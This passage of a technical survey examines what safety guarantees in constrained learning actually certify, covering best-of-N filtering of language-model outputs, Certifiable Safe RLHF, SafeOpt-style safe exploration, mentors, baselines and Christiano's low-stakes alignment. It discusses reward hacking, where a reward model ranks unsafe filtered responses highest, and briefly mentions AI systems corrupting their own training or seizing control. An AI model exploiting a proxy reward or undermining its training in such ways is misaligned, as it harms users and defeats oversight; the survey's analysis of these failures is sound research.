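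Wachi and colleagues propose keeping χ² small by clipping the learned reward to a fixed range, then maximizing the clipped reward minus a multiple of χ². With a multiple of one half and rewards between 0 and 1, χ² cannot exceed 1. In the example, the resulting policy gives C only 1.5 percent of the time. It also changes little else, since its average true reward is 0.55, compared with 0.54 for the reference policy.

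This control cannot remove the unsafe responses that the filter accepted. With χ² = 0, the final policy equals the filtered reference policy and still gives C 1 percent of the time. Reducing κ requires a better filter. Wachi and colleagues bound κ by the filter's mean squared error divided by the product of b² and the share of responses that pass. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, a threshold b of 0.95 and 90 percent of responses passing, κ is at most about 1.2 percent. Calculating this bound requires the filter's error against true safety, which developers can only estimate.

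### Experiments with language models

Wachi and colleagues tested constrained best-of-N on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. For each prompt, they sampled 256 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked those that passed with the Beaver reward model. They then used a separate classifier from the HarmBench project to check whether the returned responses were safe.

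| | Unsafe share of returned responses |
|---|---|
| One draw | 9.1% |
| 256 draws, ranked by Beaver | 13.4% |
| 256 draws, ranked by Skywork | 6.8% |
| 256 draws, ranked by Skywork with χ² control | 8.7% |

With Beaver, a larger share of the returned responses were unsafe as the number of draws grew, and their quality, as rated by another language model, fell. Picking at random among the responses that passed did not cause a similar rise in the unsafe share. At 256 draws, 11.7 percent of returned responses were unsafe because they outscored a safe response that had also passed. Another 1.6 percent were unsafe because no safe response had passed.

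Replacing Beaver with a newer reward model, Skywork, reversed the trend. The responses, the filter and the safety judgments were the same, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. Skywork tended to rank safe responses highest, and selecting its top-ranked response was safer than using χ² control, which kept the system closer to the filtered average. A good reward model can therefore correct some of a filter's mistakes.

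These results confirm the mechanism, but the effect is much milder than the theoretical worst case. Even with Beaver, 256 draws raised the unsafe share by less than half. The theorems about large N do not establish how fast a real system approaches its limit, and the favorable result with Skywork might not persist with thousands of draws. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so some of the measured safety hacking may be disagreement between two imperfect judges.

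### What Certifiable Safe RLHF certifies

Certifiable Safe RLHF replaces the changing price of Safe RLHF with a fixed penalty. Pandit and colleagues train the policy to maximize

R(π) − λ · max(0, C(π) − d),

where R is the average learned reward, C is the average learned cost and d is the limit. The penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, the policy that maximizes this objective has C(π) ≤ d + ε. Its average learned reward is also at least as high as that of the best policy within the limit.

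In the proof, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε incurs a penalty greater than R_max, which is more than it could gain by doing so. This step assumes that the best policy within the limit has an average reward of at least zero. The theorem also allows negative rewards, in which case the possible gain is 2R_max and λ has to be twice as large.

The cost in this certificate is a number between 0 and 1, produced by a classifier that Pandit and colleagues trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. The theorem limits the average cost over prompts and responses. A policy could meet a limit of 0.1 by giving responses with a cost of 1 to a tenth of all prompts and responses with a cost of 0 to the rest. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the objective enforces safety on average and not for each response.

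The theorem also applies only to the exact maximizer, which training may not reach, and it leaves out the KL penalty that they add in practice. They choose a moderate λ by experiment, without using R_max. In one test they set λ to 30. If rewards could reach 10, the theorem would then allow the average cost to exceed the limit by 1/3 of a point, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method produced safer responses than Safe RLHF in human comparisons, with a 59 percent win rate on harmlessness when ties are counted as half a win. The same evaluation also showed a gap between the learned cost and human judgment. The classifier passed 898 of 1,000 responses from the new model, but human experts judged 56 of those 898 (6.2 percent) to be unsafe.

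Pandit and colleagues also prove a guarantee for single responses. The system draws N candidates and selects the one with the highest learned reward after subtracting λ · max(0, cost − d), where cost is the learned cost and d is the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit, the selected response has a learned cost of at most d + ε, again for a large enough λ and nonnegative rewards. Because the guarantee applies to each response, a low learned cost on one response cannot offset a high learned cost on another.

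The penalty is zero for every candidate within the limit, so only the learned reward determines which of them is selected, as in constrained best-of-N. Suppose ten candidates pass and each independently has a 6.2 percent chance of being unsafe. If the reward model's ranking is unrelated to safety, the selected candidate is unsafe 6.2 percent of the time. If the model ranks every unsafe candidate above every safe one, the selected candidate is unsafe 47 percent of the time, and the certificate still holds.

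## The best policy that can be reached safely

Safe exploration methods aim to prevent the violations that constrained learners may commit while exploring. They start from at least one option known to be safe, and their benchmark is usually the best option they can certify as safe, step by step, from that start. This option can be much worse than the best safe option overall.

### How SafeOpt expands a safe set

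The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends it to several constraints and uses it to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone. The learner chooses a setting a, tests it and receives noisy measurements of its performance f(a) and safety g(a). A setting is safe if g(a) is at least zero. For example, g could be the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight, minus a required clearance.

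The learner starts with a set S₀ of settings that are known to be safe, perhaps from a simulation. It then repeats four steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. This statistical model gives an estimate and a standard deviation for f and g at every setting, including untried ones. The estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation is a confidence interval.
2. It expands the safe set by assuming that g changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings. L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the confidence interval for g at a safe setting starts at l, every setting within a distance of l/L must also be safe.
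3. It picks out the safe settings that could turn out to be the best, and those where a good measurement could expand the safe set.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest confidence interval.

The final recommendation is the safe setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

Because measurements are noisy, the learner can know g only up to some error ε. One expansion of a safe set S then adds every setting a′ for which some a in S satisfies

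g(a) − ε − L · |a − a′| ≥ 0.

Repeating the expansion from S₀ until nothing changes gives the safely reachable set. The benchmark is the highest performance within that set. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the set as the best a learner can do without violating the constraints. This holds for a learner that generalizes only through L, but other assumptions can extend the set.

### Two safe regions

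Suppose a controller has one setting, a, which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Its performance is a/10, so higher settings perform better. Its safety is 2 − |a − 2| up to a = 5 and 2 − |a − 8| above that, and a setting is safe if this value is at least 0. Settings from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 are therefore safe, and those in between are not. The best safe setting is 10, with a performance of 1.

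Let L = 1, which is correct, and ε = 0.1. If the learner starts at a = 1, where g is 1, it can certify every setting within 0.9 of its start, up to 1.9. From 1.9 it can certify settings up to 3.7, and from 2.0, up to 3.9. At 3.9, g is only 0.1, so the expansion stops. To certify anything above 6, the learner would first need a safe setting close enough to it, but every setting in the gap is unsafe.

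The benchmark is 0.39, which is the performance at setting 3.9. SafeOpt's guarantee allows a further loss of ε, so a learner that recommends 2.9 satisfies the guarantee even though it performs 0.71 below the best safe setting. More data would not help, but a learner that started at 9 would have a benchmark of 0.99 for the same robot and safety limit.

### No violations and near-optimality

Papers on safe exploration usually prove two separate claims. For SafeOpt, the claims hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, but they need different assumptions. One assumption, needed for the confidence intervals to be valid, is that the function's kernel norm is at most a known number B. This norm measures how irregular the function is by the standards of the chosen Gaussian process.

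| Claim | What SafeOpt guarantees | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| No violation during learning | Every setting the learner tries is safe | A safe start; a large enough L and B; measurements of g with zero-mean noise of known size |
| Near-optimality | After enough trials, the recommendation is within ε of the best reachable setting | All of the above, the same smoothness for f, a finite list of settings, and a model that can learn f and g from limited data |

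A learner that never leaves its starting set satisfies the first claim, like the car that always takes the slow road. The second claim can also guarantee very little. If the starting setting is barely safe, the reachable set may contain only that setting, and the learner is then optimal from the beginning.

The theorem can require a very large number of trials. In the example, with noise of size 0.1, it requires at least 7,280 · β · γ, where β is the square of the multiplier in the confidence intervals and γ measures how much the trials can reveal about f and g. If β · γ were as low as 10, the learner would need about 73,000 trials to choose among some 40 settings. Experiments on real robots use far fewer, so they usually end before the near-optimality guarantee applies.

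The safety claim also applies only to the g the learner measures. If a sensor overstates the distance to an obstacle by 10 centimetres, the noise no longer averages to zero, and the robot may come 10 centimetres too close at a setting the method certified as safe.

### Competing with the best safe setting anywhere

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, point out that SafeOpt's benchmark varies with the starting set. They replace it with the best of all settings whose safety exceeds the threshold by at least ε. This benchmark is never lower than SafeOpt's, and in the example it is 0.99 wherever the learner starts.

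Their algorithm first samples settings at random from the starting set until its estimate of the safety function is accurate enough to certify the best setting. It then picks the certified setting with the highest optimistic estimate of performance. Their theorem bounds total regret over the run, whereas SafeOpt's covers only the final recommendation. Their method also does not need L.

They instead need a starting set whose measurements determine the safety function everywhere. Suppose g is known to be a quadratic, such as (a − 4)(a − 6)/10, which is also negative only between 4 and 6. Exact measurements at 1, 2 and 3 determine the whole curve, so the learner can certify a = 10 without trying anything in the gap. But if each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, the estimate at a = 10 has a typical error of about 7.8, while the true value is 2.4. The learner would need about 100 measurements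 at each of the three settings to be confident that 10 is safe.

The requirement grows quickly with the complexity of g. For a linear safety function of d variables, Amani and colleagues need about d suitable starting settings. For the popular Gaussian kernel, which allows much more varied functions, they need a number of order (d + log(T/ε))^d for T rounds. Their experiments used two variables, 500 rounds and ε = 0.01, which gives about 164 starting settings if the constant is 1, but there were only 100 settings in total. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still work with fewer.

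In simulations with a large starting set, their algorithm had lower regret than SafeOpt, whose reachable set did not include the best safe setting. Their algorithm performed poorly when the starting set was small because it could not learn enough to expand the set.

### Jumping the gap with a backup

Another way to cross the gap is to monitor the robot during each trial. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event, either safe or unsafe. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) has a controller intervene during the trial, which is possible because a robot usually takes time to reach an unsafe state.

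GoSafe first runs SafeOpt. It then learns which physical states, such as positions and speeds, a known safe controller can recover from. Finally, it tries settings from anywhere in the range, including ones it has not certified. If the robot reaches the edge of the known recoverable states, a backup controller takes over. In the example, GoSafe could try a = 8 without passing through 5.

GoSafe has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt, but its reachable set also includes every setting whose trial never triggers the backup. It is guaranteed to find the global safe optimum if the optimal setting keeps the robot away from the edge of the largest set of states that the learner can establish as recoverable. Nobody can check this condition in advance, because it depends on the optimal setting. A setting that swings the robot through a risky-looking state before settling may be safe, but GoSafe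 would interrupt it every time.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a pendulum that a motorized arm has to keep upright. After 20 trials with SafeOpt and 100 to learn about recovery, GoSafe searched globally. It interrupted most of the global trials but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pendulum never fell. A method that tolerates failures found a similar controller after only 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but the pendulum failed 10 times in the first run and 7 in the second. The theorem assumes continuous monitoring, but the researchers took 50 measurements a second, so they switched to the backup early. Switching to a backup would not help with actions that do their damage immediately.

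### A smaller safe set for less computation

The computing time needed to fit a Gaussian process with the basic method grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of measurements at nearby settings. In a simulation of a robot arm with seven joints, the last update of their method, CoLSafe, took 12.3 seconds after about 400 trials, while SafeOpt's took around an hour. CoLSafe's safe set stopped growing within 60 trials, and SafeOpt's eventually became larger.

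Both methods are guaranteed to be near-optimal within a reachable set, but the sets differ. Averaging over settings up to a distance λ away can give an error of L · λ, however much data the learner has. CoLSafe therefore needs an error allowance β̄ greater than L · λ. Its reachable set requires a safety margin of 2β̄, and its final recommendation may fall short of the best setting in that set by another 2β̄.

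In the one-dimensional example with β̄ = 0.3, the reachable set ends at 3.4 instead of 3.9. The allowed shortfall is 0.6, which is more than the benchmark's performance of 0.34, so any safe setting would satisfy the guarantee. A smaller λ tightens the guarantee but requires more trials. In the simulated arm, L was 1.75 and λ was 0.5, so the allowed shortfall was at least 1.75 in units of reward.

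### From settings to whole policies

SafeOpt suits controllers with a few adjustable numbers. In *ACTSAFE*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) apply the same benchmark to reinforcement learning, where the learner expands a set of safe policies. Their constraint is a limit on expected cost per episode, as in the constrained decision processes of the last section. They prove that every episode respects the limit and that the final policy is within ε of the best policy reachable after H expansions. The number of episodes this takes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

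For a robot that moves through an unknown space, reachability also has a physical meaning. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) counts a location as explorable only if the robot can get there safely and return to a known safe area. A dead-end alley that a car can enter but not turn around in is therefore outside the benchmark, even if nothing in the alley is dangerous. The paper assumes that the car's dynamics are known and only the obstacles are unknown.

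### Policy priors

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy, called the prior, which comes from a simulator or earlier data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets a new policy act until a safety check fails. Before each action, the check adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior. If the limit is 5, the cost so far is 3 and the estimate is 2.2, the total exceeds the limit and the prior takes over for the rest of the episode. The new policy trains in a learned simulation that ends whenever the check would fail, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from there. This encourages the new policy to avoid triggering the prior when it can safely earn more itself.

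Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode keeps expected cost within the limit. Their regret bound uses the best policy for the true constrained problem as its benchmark, instead of the best policy in a reachable set. The proof splits the regret in each episode into two parts:

- the reward that the optimal policy would lose if it had to obey the current safety check
- the gap between the best policy for the planning problem, which includes that check, and the policy the learner found.

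If the optimal policy earns 10 without the check and 7 with it, and the learner earns 6, then the learner's regret is 4, of which 3 comes from the check and 1 from imperfect planning. Both parts shrink as the model improves. The optimal policy is safe, so a more accurate check interrupts it less often.

Total regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. Ignoring logarithmic factors, average regret is guaranteed to vanish only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). This is a much stronger condition than the sublinear growth that SafeOpt needs.

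To go beyond the reachable-set benchmark, the learner needs a prior that meets strong conditions. The prior must stay within the limit in every model that fits the initial knowledge, and its expected cost from every state must be no higher than the optimal policy's. For example, if the best route runs beside a cliff, the prior must be able to take over there and continue at least as safely as the optimal policy would, even if it would never have gone near the cliff on its own. The prior must also act with some randomness, which the proof uses to relate the optimal policy's actions to data the learner can collect safely.

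In simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those the prior had trained on, SOOPER stayed within the limits throughout learning and performed at least as well as the other methods that stayed within them. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five runs, it ended with roughly twice the prior's reward and met the constraint throughout. These versions of SOOPER estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and the theorem covers them only if the resulting ranges contain the true dynamics. The constraint still applies to expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of entering particular states to future work.

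### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

An L that is too large mainly slows learning. With L = 2 in the one-dimensional example, the learner needs seven expansions instead of three and stops at 3.8 instead of 3.9. An L that is too small removes the safety guarantee. With L = 0.5, an accurate measurement at a = 2 appears to certify every setting up to 5.8, including 18 unsafe ones. The learner would probably try one of these soon, because SafeOpt favours settings whose outcomes are uncertain.

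The proof for CoLSafe shows exactly where the argument fails. For a newly certified setting a′ near a safe setting a, with a safety threshold of zero, it uses the chain

0 ≤ l(a) − L · |a − a′| ≤ g(a) − L · |a − a′| ≤ g(a′).

The first inequality is the rule for expanding the set, the second holds if the confidence interval is valid, and the third is the smoothness assumption. If L is too small, the third can fail, and δ does not account for that failure.

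Data can sometimes reveal the mistake. Measurements at 1 and 2 would show g changing by 1 over a distance of 1, which contradicts L = 0.5. But if g changed slowly near the start and fell steeply at the edge, every measurement near the start would be consistent with the wrong constant. Baumann and colleagues suggest estimating L from data in future versions of CoLSafe. That would make L easier to choose, but the estimate could be wrong for the same reason.

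A wrong kernel norm has a similar effect. SafeOpt's theorem multiplies the standard deviation by

B + 4σ · √(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)),

where σ is the size of the noise. With σ = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is about 3.3 for B = 2 and 11.3 for B = 10. Someone who assumed 2 when the truth was 10 would use intervals less than a third as wide as the theorem requires.

An experiment by As and colleagues illustrates the danger of understating uncertainty, though it did not vary L or B. On two simulated balancing tasks, their full method satisfied the safety constraints throughout learning. A version that planned with the model's average prediction and ignored its uncertainty violated them. On harder tasks with camera images, even the full method first needed 200,000 steps of data collection during which violations carried no penalty.

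Many successful experiments do not use the constants from the theorems. Amani and colleagues note that earlier SafeOpt experiments decided what was safe from the Gaussian process alone, without L. The pendulum experiment with GoSafe fixed β at 3 instead of calculating it from the formula. The absence of failures suggests that the methods can tolerate some departure from the theory on those machines. It does not show that the theorem's probability of safety holds for them, or for a new machine whose safety function may have a steeper edge.

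## A baseline or a mentor

A learner with no known safe start has to try something unknown, and some mistakes are permanent. For example, driving well after a fatal crash does not make up for it.

### Two environments that look the same

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner makes an irreversible choice between two untried actions. From then on, it receives a reward of 1 at every step if it chose one action and 0 if it chose the other. The two possible environments differ only in which action leads to which reward.

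The learner has no data, so its first choice has the same probabilities in both environments. If it picks the first action with probability p, its expected loss over the next 1,000 steps is 1,000 · (1 − p) when the second action is the trap and 1,000 · p when the first one is. The two losses add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more. This holds for every algorithm, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps.

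Most regret theorems rule out this problem by assuming that the learner is reset after each episode, that it can get from any situation to any other, or that the loss from a single action is limited. Another approach is to compare the learner with the optimal policy only in the situations the learner reaches. Every action in the trap earns 0, so under this comparison a trapped learner has no further regret. Plaut and colleagues instead run the benchmark and the learner separately from the same start, so a trapped learner's regret rises by 1 at every step.

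An option to do nothing only partly helps. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, let the learner either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Committing is better than abstaining in a familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose that L = 1 and the learner meets 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. Committing might earn 1 every time or −999 every time. A learner that never commits forgoes 1,000 in the first case, and a learner that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. Abstaining gives no information about which case is real, so the learner's expected regret is at least 499.5 in one of them.

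Liaw and Plaut also give an algorithm that commits only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and only where the data do not show that committing is harmful. The trusted distance grows with the length of the run. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, average regret tends to zero, but the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### A mentor as the benchmark

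In the Heaven or Hell problem, the learner can find the right action by asking one question of someone who knows it. Several papers therefore give the learner a mentor, which is a person or an existing policy that can choose an action on request. The benchmark is then the mentor's performance, which may be far from optimal.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealized agent that assigns probabilities to many possible worlds and updates them as it observes. The agent selects worlds from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those worlds.

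Suppose the agent gives probability 0.90 to a world where an untried action is worth 0.9, 0.08 to a world where it is worth 0, and 0.02 to other worlds. A familiar action is worth 0.6 in all of them. The untried action is worth at least 0.81 on average, so an ordinary agent would try it. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to consider the first two worlds, so it keeps to the familiar action.

An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it sometimes hands the decision to the mentor. It does this when the mentor would do sufficiently better according to a random draw from the agent's beliefs, or when the agent's own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the limit the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks the mentor tends to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin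 between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time.

This comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already fallen into a trap can satisfy it. Protection against traps comes from a separate theorem about events that have never happened before. A sufficiently pessimistic agent considers a world identical to the real one, except that all reward stops forever once such an event occurs. No observation before the event can count against this world, so the agent continues to treat it as possible. Causing the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

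If w is the initial probability of the imagined world, the agent causes the event for the first time with probability at most (1 − β)/w. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it. But w may be as small as one in a million, and guaranteeing a risk of at most 1 percent would then require β to be at least 0.99999999. The same bound applies to welcome novelties, such as the first use of a better drug. Cohen and Hutter note that the agent is impractical to compute except for very simple sets of worlds, and their performance results do not establish how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

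### How many questions it takes

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove results with explicit rates. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the objective is the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If the payoff is 0.999 in every round, the probability of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is 37 percent. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

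Without further assumptions, the learner has to keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and a wrong action carries at most a 0.005 percent risk of catastrophe. A learner that asks 1,000 questions knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100 percent.

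Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. The second, called local generalization, is that the mentor's answer in one situation stays nearly as good in similar ones, with a loss of at most L times the distance between the situations. Whether the second assumption holds depends on how the system represents a situation. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots larger than 3 millimetres on an X-ray, a representation that used only size would wrongly treat 3 and 3.1 millimetres as similar.

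The algorithm predicts the mentor's action from past answers. It follows the prediction if the mentor has chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise it queries the mentor. It also sometimes queries the mentor at random to improve its predictions. Good predictions limit the number of mistakes, and querying in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one.

With n dimensions and T rounds, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. With a million rounds, one dimension and constants set to 1, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.01 below the mentor's, and it asks in 10 percent of rounds. With ten dimensions instead, the bound on regret is 0.52 and the learner asks in 72 percent of rounds.

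The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to total reward in environments with permanent traps. Suppose the learner's total chance of going wrong where the mentor would not is at most R over T steps. One such mistake can lose the reward of every remaining step, so regret is at most about T · R. Average regret therefore vanishes only if R tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that it does, and that in n dimensions, average regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor a question both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)). In ten dimensions, the learner would still have asked on a tenth of all steps after 10²² steps.

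They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It is slow to compute and needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is a major open problem. An initial dataset of the mentor's decisions might reduce the number of questions considerably.

### When the mentor errs

A learner with zero regret against a mentor has the mentor's risks. If the mentor has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, a learner that matches the mentor exactly has a 63 percent chance of causing one within 1,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge that their bound becomes trivial when the mentor is almost sure to fail eventually. They argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to build the system.

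A learner need not inherit its mentor's less serious errors. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues describes an earlier result by Kosoy that if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one, the learner's reward approaches the optimum, even when the mentor usually chooses badly. The result assumes a finite number of situations and possible environments.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem bounds the chance that the agent is the first to cause an event, but the mentor may cause the event by mistake while acting on the agent's behalf. The event then has a precedent, and the bound no longer applies to the agent repeating it.

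### No worse than a baseline

Another modest benchmark is the policy already in use, usually called the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) calls a new policy "safe" if it is guaranteed to perform better than the baseline. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) use a slightly weaker condition. With probability above 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return must be no more than ζ below the baseline's.

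A common method copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. Suppose a hospital's current policy gives three treatments to 60, 30 and 10 percent of patients with some condition, and the records contain 24, 12 and 4 cases. If the threshold is 10 cases, the new policy keeps giving the third treatment to 10 percent of patients and gives the rest whichever of the other two looks better. If the third treatment is harmful, the new policy does as much harm with it as the old one did, so it is no worse in that respect.

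The theoretical guarantee requires a lot of data. In an example with 100 situations, four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a policy's value lies between −20 and 20. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 with 95 percent probability, the general formula requires about 87 million observations of an action in a situation before the new policy may depart from the baseline there. Engelen and colleagues note that practitioners usually pick this threshold by hand. With a threshold of 100, the guaranteed limit on the loss in this example would exceed the whole range of possible values. Engelen and colleagues' own method needs far less data because it pools observations governed by the same unknown probability, such as the failure rate of one component across many configurations.

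*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead tests the whole policy and adopts it only if a lower confidence bound on its average gain over the baseline is positive. If the estimated gain is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01, the 95 percent bound is about 0.014 and the new policy passes. With a standard error of 0.02, the bound is slightly negative and the baseline is kept. In simulations, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 percent of the time. Because the test uses only the average gain, a policy that helped 90 percent of people by 0.05 and hurt the other 10 percent by 0.15 would also pass.

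Some definitions of safety allow a known loss. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) requires the expected reward during data collection to be at least a fraction α of the current policy's. At α = 0.9, a "safe" policy may earn up to 10 percent less than the one it replaces.

For language models, the bound for correlated proxies also used the reference policy as its benchmark, but it required a correlation that nobody can observe directly. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, assume that developers have a record of true rewards, such as whether each answer was correct. Their method uses this record to estimate the gain in average reward for each candidate N in best-of-N sampling. It then picks the N whose gain has the highest lower confidence bound, or uses a single draw if no bound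 is positive.

Schweisthal and colleagues call the result a "no-harm guarantee". As the record grows, the chance that the chosen N has a lower average reward than a single draw falls to at most α, the error rate the developer sets. This is useful protection against reward hacking. In their tests on grade-school mathematics, the reward model's score kept rising with N, while accuracy could peak and then fall. Their cautious rule chose a harmful N less often than a rule that picked the N with the highest estimated accuracy.

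But "harm" here means a lower average. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses and the reward model scores it highly. Choosing the best of 64 responses can make that answer almost 64 times as likely, or about once in 1,600. If the answer's true reward is 0 and other answers average 0.6, the change lowers average reward by less than 0.0004, so a gain of 0.05 on ordinary prompts easily outweighs it. A record of 10,000 responses from the original model would probably not contain such an answer.

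"Safety" can also refer to a running total. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, consider a learner that spreads its choices over several experts and then sees the loss from each expert's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. They use "baseline safety" to mean that total expected regret against one trusted strategy stays nearly constant. Their algorithm stays close to the trusted strategy at first and moves away as evidence against it builds up. Over T rounds, its regret against that strategy is of order (log T)², and it also competes with the best expert.

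They suggest a standard medical protocol as an example of a trusted strategy. If a loss of 1 meant a death and the constant were 1, the guarantee would allow about 191 more expected deaths than the protocol over a million patients. It would also allow 10,191 patients to die whom the protocol would have saved, as long as 10,000 others survived who would have died under it. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees the outcome of every option, which is realistic for stock prices but not for treatments that a patient never received.

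### How a sum hides a disaster

Over a million decisions, a regret of √T is 1,000. That averages only 0.001 per decision, but it allows 1,000 complete failures if losses range up to 1.

Rescaling the losses does not help. Suppose a disaster is as bad as a million ordinary failures. To keep losses between 0 and 1, a disaster has to count as 1 and an ordinary failure as 0.000001. A bound of 1,000 still permits 1,000 disasters, and it now puts practically no limit on ordinary failures, because it would take a billion of them to reach it.

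The bound on total regret must be well below 1 to make a disaster unlikely. If the benchmark never causes a disaster and the learner's expected total regret is 0.01, the chance of any disaster is at most 1 percent by Markov's inequality. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the run gets longer. They prove that it does for both the sum and the product of the payoffs, but only with a mentor and local generalization.

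### When no single decision matters much

Average regret may be enough if disasters of this kind cannot happen. Christiano (2021) makes this assumption in *Low-Stakes Alignment* to separate finding a good training objective from preventing sudden catastrophes. Stakes are low if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to retrain the system. This definition excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people.

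Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves like an aligned model, one that acts as people want, at every later step. Let ρ be the largest difference that one output can make to U_t, and let k be the number of steps before a model trained on new data comes into use. The goal is a total utility within order

ρ · k · √T

of an aligned model's. With ρ = 1, k = 10, a million decisions and a constant of 1, the shortfall is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. In the Heaven or Hell problem with 1,000 steps, a single choice can cost 1,000, so ρ is 1,000. Even with k = 1, the limit is then about 32,000, far more than the 1,000 at stake.

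The argument first splits the total loss into one loss per decision. Suppose an aligned model would achieve a utility of 10. After the system's first decision, the most that aligned behavior could still achieve is 9.8, after the second 9.7, and after the third 9.4. The losses for the three decisions are therefore 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to the total loss of 0.6. Each decision's loss includes all its later consequences, so a permanent mistake counts in full against the decision that caused it.

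The argument also requires that training keep these losses small. When situations change, the system may do badly for a while, but developers keep retraining it on the new cases, and low stakes limit the damage. For convex losses and a fixed benchmark, gradient descent, the standard training method, has regret of order √T. Christiano acknowledges that neural networks do not have convex losses, but he replies that imperfect training handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. That comparison seems reasonable for choosing between training methods, but it weakens the benchmark, because the best model that training can find may still do worse than the people it replaces.

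The argument also assumes a perfect objective, which means knowing U_t. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute it, because whether a decision was right may depend on facts that emerge years later. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time.

Low stakes give little protection if the objective is wrong. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards slow every large change, but AI systems still cause great harm through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. If an objective omits 0.01 units of harm per decision, a million decisions do 10,000 units of harm, and none of it appears as regret on that objective.

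The low-stakes assumption is also harder to meet than it may sound, because k counts decisions, not days. If a model makes a million decisions a day and developers retrain it weekly, k is 7 million. With ρ = 1, the limit after a year is about 134 billion, although the model has made only 365 million decisions. A sharper analysis might lower this limit. Retraining after every thousand decisions would reduce it to about 19 million, or 0.05 per decision.

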